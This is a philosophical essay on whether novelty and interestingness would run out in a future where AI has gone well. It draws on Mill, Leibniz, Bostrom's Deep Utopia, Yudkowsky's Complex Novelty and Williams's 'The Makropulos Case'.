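Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, cites Mill in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a future in which AI has gone well, nobody needs to do anything for a practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature as they like, and he asks what would be left to live for. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, he spends many pages on whether very long lives and astronomical populations would exhaust interestingness, the value a life or activity has from being interesting, not merely from feeling interesting.

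Mill feared running out of new music because tunes lose their charm with repetition and he saw no room for many more composers like Weber. In The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024), the reviewer writes instead that Mill was depressed at the prospect of too little music "to keep everyone happy all day". But a single opera can fill any number of days if the audience doesn't mind repeats. The reviewer also confuses the worry about music with Mill's separate question about whether life would still please anyone after the reformers had succeeded. His reply that there are already more Beatles and Bob Dylan bootlegs than people can cope with doesn't address Mill's fear, because another bootleg adds hours of music but hardly a new kind of music.

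Bostrom's own forecast is rather close to Mill's. He expects objective interestingness to peak around when people build superintelligent machines, and perhaps to stay very high for a decade or so. It would then trail off to levels below even history's stagnant periods, because the most important discoveries may be over by then. His forecast applies the idea of innovation as mining to every field.

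### Finite minds and finite books

One argument for exhaustion relies only on the mind's finite memory. A mind that stores *b* bits can be in at most 2^*b* different states. If it lives for ever without growing, it must eventually return to a state it has been in before. If nothing outside affects it, and each state determines the next, it will then repeat the same loop for ever. A mind that receives input from outside need not loop, just as the digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern although there are only ten different digits. Even so, it must eventually stop entering new states.

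This limit is very loose. A memory of 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of ordinary computer text, has roughly 1.3 × 10^30 states. A mind that small, entering a thousand new states every second, would need 40 billion billion years to get through them. A mind can also escape the limit by growing slowly. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so a mind that adds one bit whenever its age doubles need never repeat a state.

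Remembering a long life is much harder. If, for illustration, a mind can hold 10^15 bits and keeps ten megabytes of each day, it will be full in about 34,000 years. After that it must grow, forget, or stop forming memories. It can't grow forever if it can only reach a finite amount of matter and energy, so eventually it has to forget. This limit comes long before the other one and is probably more important.

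Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, made a similar argument about books. In a fragment of 1715, he supposed that 100 million letters would be enough for a full public history of one year. An alphabet of twenty-four letters allows 24^100,000,000 books of that length, a number with about 138 million digits, though nearly all of the books would be gibberish. If humanity lasted for more years than there are possible books, two years would have to share the same history word for word.

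Leibniz thought matter was infinitely divisible, so two years could still differ in ways too fine for any book to record. He also thought that once people had found all the short theorems, they would need longer ones, and minds able to grasp them. He therefore expected humanity to change, also because always sounding the same string would not suit the divine harmony.

The philosopher P.D. Magnus (2021), in *Torment and interpolations*, extends Mill's argument to songs, because lyrics also use a finite alphabet. He objects that the number of good songs, though finite, may be too large for musicians to get through in the lifetime of the universe. He may well be right about songs, but his objection concerns melodies and lyrics, not veins. He adds that performers can vary timbre, timing and expression in infinitely many ways. This objection is weaker, since a listener with a finite memory can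 tell only finitely many performances apart.

As with melodies, we cannot infer how many combinations of ideas are interesting from how many are possible. The fact that ideas combine therefore does not by itself answer the arguments that interesting things would run out, even though a thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, each pair may suggest something new, and the results can combine in turn.

### The table legs

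Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, begins *Complex Novelty* (2008) with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as a computer program. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before taking up carpentry, he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and then contributed new results to group theory.

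Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Each table leg is a new object, and Peer presumably enters a new state of mind whenever he finishes one, but he learns nothing from the last leg that he didn't learn from the others. On this view, learning something new is what matters. In Yudkowsky's own example, someone who works out how to solve their first Rubik's Cube discovers quite general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second cube is still difficult, but they learn less from it, and they probably won't learn anything as fundamental from a larger cube.

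Learning makes later problems less fun, and smarter minds learn faster, so they ought to get bored sooner. Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee cannot run out of Rubik's Cubes because it cannot understand even one. Problems are fun when they are neither trivial nor impossible. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy, but others that were impossible become merely very hard, and a larger mind can take on problems that a smaller one could not understand.

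He argues that the supply grows quickly enough, because the number of problems a mind of size *N* can represent grows as 2^*N*. Even if the number worth its time grew only as *N*^2, he thinks, there would be far more than the mind could use. With the 10^15 bits assumed above, that would be 10^30 problems, or about 3 × 10^22 years' work at one a second. The same mind could remember at most 10^15 separate lessons, at one bit each, so its memory would fill long before it ran out of problems. Yudkowsky accepts something like this, and expects minds to move up to a larger size after exploring only a tiny part of what their old size allowed.

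The new problems might not be as good as the old ones. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has collected every deep mathematical insight and is left with facts like 845 × 109 = 92,105. Such facts never run out, but hardly anyone would want to spend eternity on them. Yet another tune in the style of Mozart would similarly add little to music.

Yudkowsky uses the busy beaver numbers to suggest that deep insights might never run out. The busy beaver number for *n* is the most steps that a simple computing machine with *n* internal states can take before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. For one to four states the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five, Yudkowsky gave 47,176,870 as the value mathematicians believed to be right, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can compute the number for every *n*, so each size may involve some behaviour that earlier lessons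 don't cover.

Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems about right. It shows that there is always more mathematics to learn, but not that what remains is interesting. A reader of the post objected that solving yet another arbitrary mathematical problem is no better than carving another table leg. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on minds that can keep growing, which is impossible in a finite world.

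He may also be a little unfair to Peer. In the passage he quotes, a program that Peer has attached to himself changes his vocation at random intervals. Peer finds table legs enthralling because the program makes him do so, not because he has run out of better things to do, and it may make him just as keen on opera again next year.

### Finer standards and the kaleidoscope

Bostrom is less sure than Yudkowsky that the supply of interesting things is inexhaustible. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes his example of someone who spends a billion years appreciating art. AI could produce new works faster than anyone could enjoy them, but the space of possible art might still run out. Bostrom suggests that people could then adjust their standards of interest a little to notice ever finer differences.

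Adjusting one's standards could mean two things. One is learning to hear real differences that one used to miss, as a trained musician does. Among the melodies of twelve notes drawn from eight pitches, a listener who ignores differences of one or two notes may find as few as 20.7 million distinct ones, while one who counts every difference will find all 68.7 billion. That gain is large but limited, because nobody can make more distinctions than the melodies contain. The other is starting to care about differences that one used to notice but think trivial, as Peer has done with table legs. It is hard to see why that should count as finding more interesting things.

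Bostrom also compares a life without further growth to a kaleidoscope. Its rules and the range of its patterns are fixed, but the patterns keep changing, so there is sameness at one level and "inexhaustible richness and novelty" at others. A kaleidoscope has a finite number of patterns, but the number can be large enough for most purposes. If twenty pieces could each settle in ten positions, there would be 10^20 patterns, and seeing them all at one per second would take about three trillion years.

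Comparing the future to a kaleidoscope helps with only half of Mill's worry. A kaleidoscope makes new patterns under fixed rules, much as a composer writes new melodies within a familiar style. Mill wanted composers who would create new styles, which is more like inventing a different toy. If the future resembles a kaleidoscope, he was wrong that listeners would run short of tunes but right that composers like Mozart would stop appearing.

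New patterns can also be dull if they are predictable. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of weightlifting in a world where scientists understand genes and training perfectly. A computer could predict exactly how much each athlete would lift. Even if no two careers were alike, the sport would lose most of its interest. Team games would stay more interesting, since gusts of wind would still leave some results in doubt.

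### New to the listener or new to the world

How soon novelty runs out also depends on whether the music must be new to one listener or new to everyone. Mill's premise that the pleasure of a tune fades with familiarity concerns listeners, who need only tunes they have not heard, or not heard lately. But he draws a conclusion about composers, who need music that nobody has written.

A very large population threatens originality much more than enjoyment. If ten billion people each discovered one melody a year that nobody had found before, they would use up all 68.7 billion in less than seven years. But one person who listened to a new melody every minute, day and night, would need about 130,000 years to hear them all, however many other people there were.

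The reader of *Complex Novelty* who compared arbitrary mathematical problems to table legs thought that technology would make this worse. If people could copy insights directly between brains, learning one slowly might seem like a pretence, and only an insight new to everyone would be worth having. That doesn't seem inevitable, since people still solve chess problems when the answers are in the back of the book, and someone who discovers Weber at twenty really enjoys him, even though others already know his music.

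### The tedium of endless life

Novelty may run out for at least some people. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. His example, Elina Makropulos, comes from a play by Karel Čapek that Janáček turned into an opera. She has taken an elixir of life and been forty-two for three hundred years. She is a celebrated singer, but she says that singing and silence are now the same to her. She eventually refuses another dose and dies.

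Williams thinks that what he calls categorical desires keep us going. These desires, such as the wish to finish a great work, give us a reason to stay alive, whereas others, such as wanting a comfortable bed for the night, depend on our being alive anyway. He argues that someone with a fixed character will eventually satisfy or lose all their categorical desires, because everything meaningful that could happen to a person of that character will have happened. If their character changes enough for them to acquire quite new desires, it is unclear why the earlier person should look forward to that future.

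This is a serious problem for forgetting as a remedy. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a bored inhabitant of utopia might spend a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of any other existence. Everything would be fresh, but if Williams is right, the person who chose this would have little more reason to look forward to it than to somebody else's life. Forgetting only *Oberon* would be a much smaller sacrifice.

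John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams overlooks pleasures we can repeat. Some pleasures leave us with no desire to repeat them. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may not want to climb it again. But the desire for good food, sex and listening to music comes back, provided we space them out. Fischer argued that an endless life with a suitable mixture of these need not be boring.

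Mill conceded Fischer's condition about spacing when he wrote that a break can revive the pleasure of a tune. A listener who enjoys music for eight hours a day, and who must rest for a year from each three-minute tune, needs only 58,400 tunes to go on for ever. This assumes that the rest restores the pleasure completely. If each return is only 99 per cent as good as the one before, the pleasure falls below 1 per cent of the original after about 460 years, and all the hearings in an endless life give no more pleasure in total than 100 first hearings. A slight permanent loss each time, too small for anyone to notice in an ordinary lifetime, would therefore make Williams right about that tune.

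Magnus points out that many people have favourite songs they still enjoy after many replays, and that a cover can make even an overfamiliar song enjoyable again. This is evidence against Mill's unqualified claim that the pleasure of mere tune fades with familiarity. It is weaker evidence about immortality, because no one has lived long enough to test whether a favourite song stays enjoyable for a thousand years.

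Bostrom uses the example of tea instead. He says the works of Shakespeare might yield nothing more of interest after some decades of study, but a nice cup of tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total of table legs, presumably as a joke about Peer or Yudkowsky. The objection to table legs doesn't apply to tea, because nobody drinks tea to learn something. It is less clear whether tea could give anyone a categorical desire. Williams could say that it makes life pleasant for those who already want to live, but the modest pleasure of *Oberon* helped Mill to recover, which counts slightly against him.

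### Boredom without the feeling

Nobody has to feel bored in Bostrom's utopia. He supposes that people have what he calls autopotency, which *New Book Summary* defines as the ability to modify ourselves and our own internal states, so they could remove the feeling. For Astral Codex Ten, the remaining problem is therefore that people might be wrong to feel happy and full of purpose.

Williams had already considered something similar. He regarded boredom as almost a kind of perception, a response to how little one's surroundings have to offer. Both bored and contented people can misjudge how much that is. Someone could keep an immortal content at every moment by removing any awareness of other interests and possibilities, so that the immortal never noticed what was missing. On this view, stopping Peer from being bored by table legs only removes his awareness of how little they offer.

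For Mill's listener, though, a cure of this kind might be enough. If mere tune gives a direct physical pleasure, as Mill's note of 1869 suggests, then a tune that pleases the ear as much as ever has lost nothing, and there is no further fact that the listener fails to perceive. The same cure would not help the succession of composers, because making an audience hear its thousandth imitation of Weber as a revelation does not create a new kind of musical beauty.

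How much it would matter if interesting things ran out depends on why interestingness is valuable. Bostrom's leading explanation is that people care about it because evolution gave them an instinct to learn and explore, since ancestors who sought out new situations picked up useful skills. In a world with nothing useful left to discover, the instinct would no longer serve that purpose. This makes it less obvious that losing interestingness would be a tragedy, though it doesn't prove that interestingness is worthless, since the love of music may have a similar origin. Bostrom also observes that none of his lectures can interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they were given at the age of one, yet few adults think their lives have got worse every year since.

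In the Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that minds in the far future would share Bostrom's values. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour or having innumerable descendants, which mattered greatly to people in other times. Future minds may similarly care little about novelty. But if people now have any influence over what those minds will be like, they can't leave it to those minds to decide whether novelty matters, because they would be helping to shape what those minds care about.

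Bostrom's main consolation is that even if life in utopia lacked something, intense pleasure and beauty might make up for it. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, objects that this requires an account of how to weigh one kind of value against another, which Bostrom does not provide. Hammerton is writing about lost meaning, but the objection applies equally to lost interestingness. Anyone who judges whether the pleasure of a million years of excellent tea outweighs the end of musical invention has to justify how they weigh the two.
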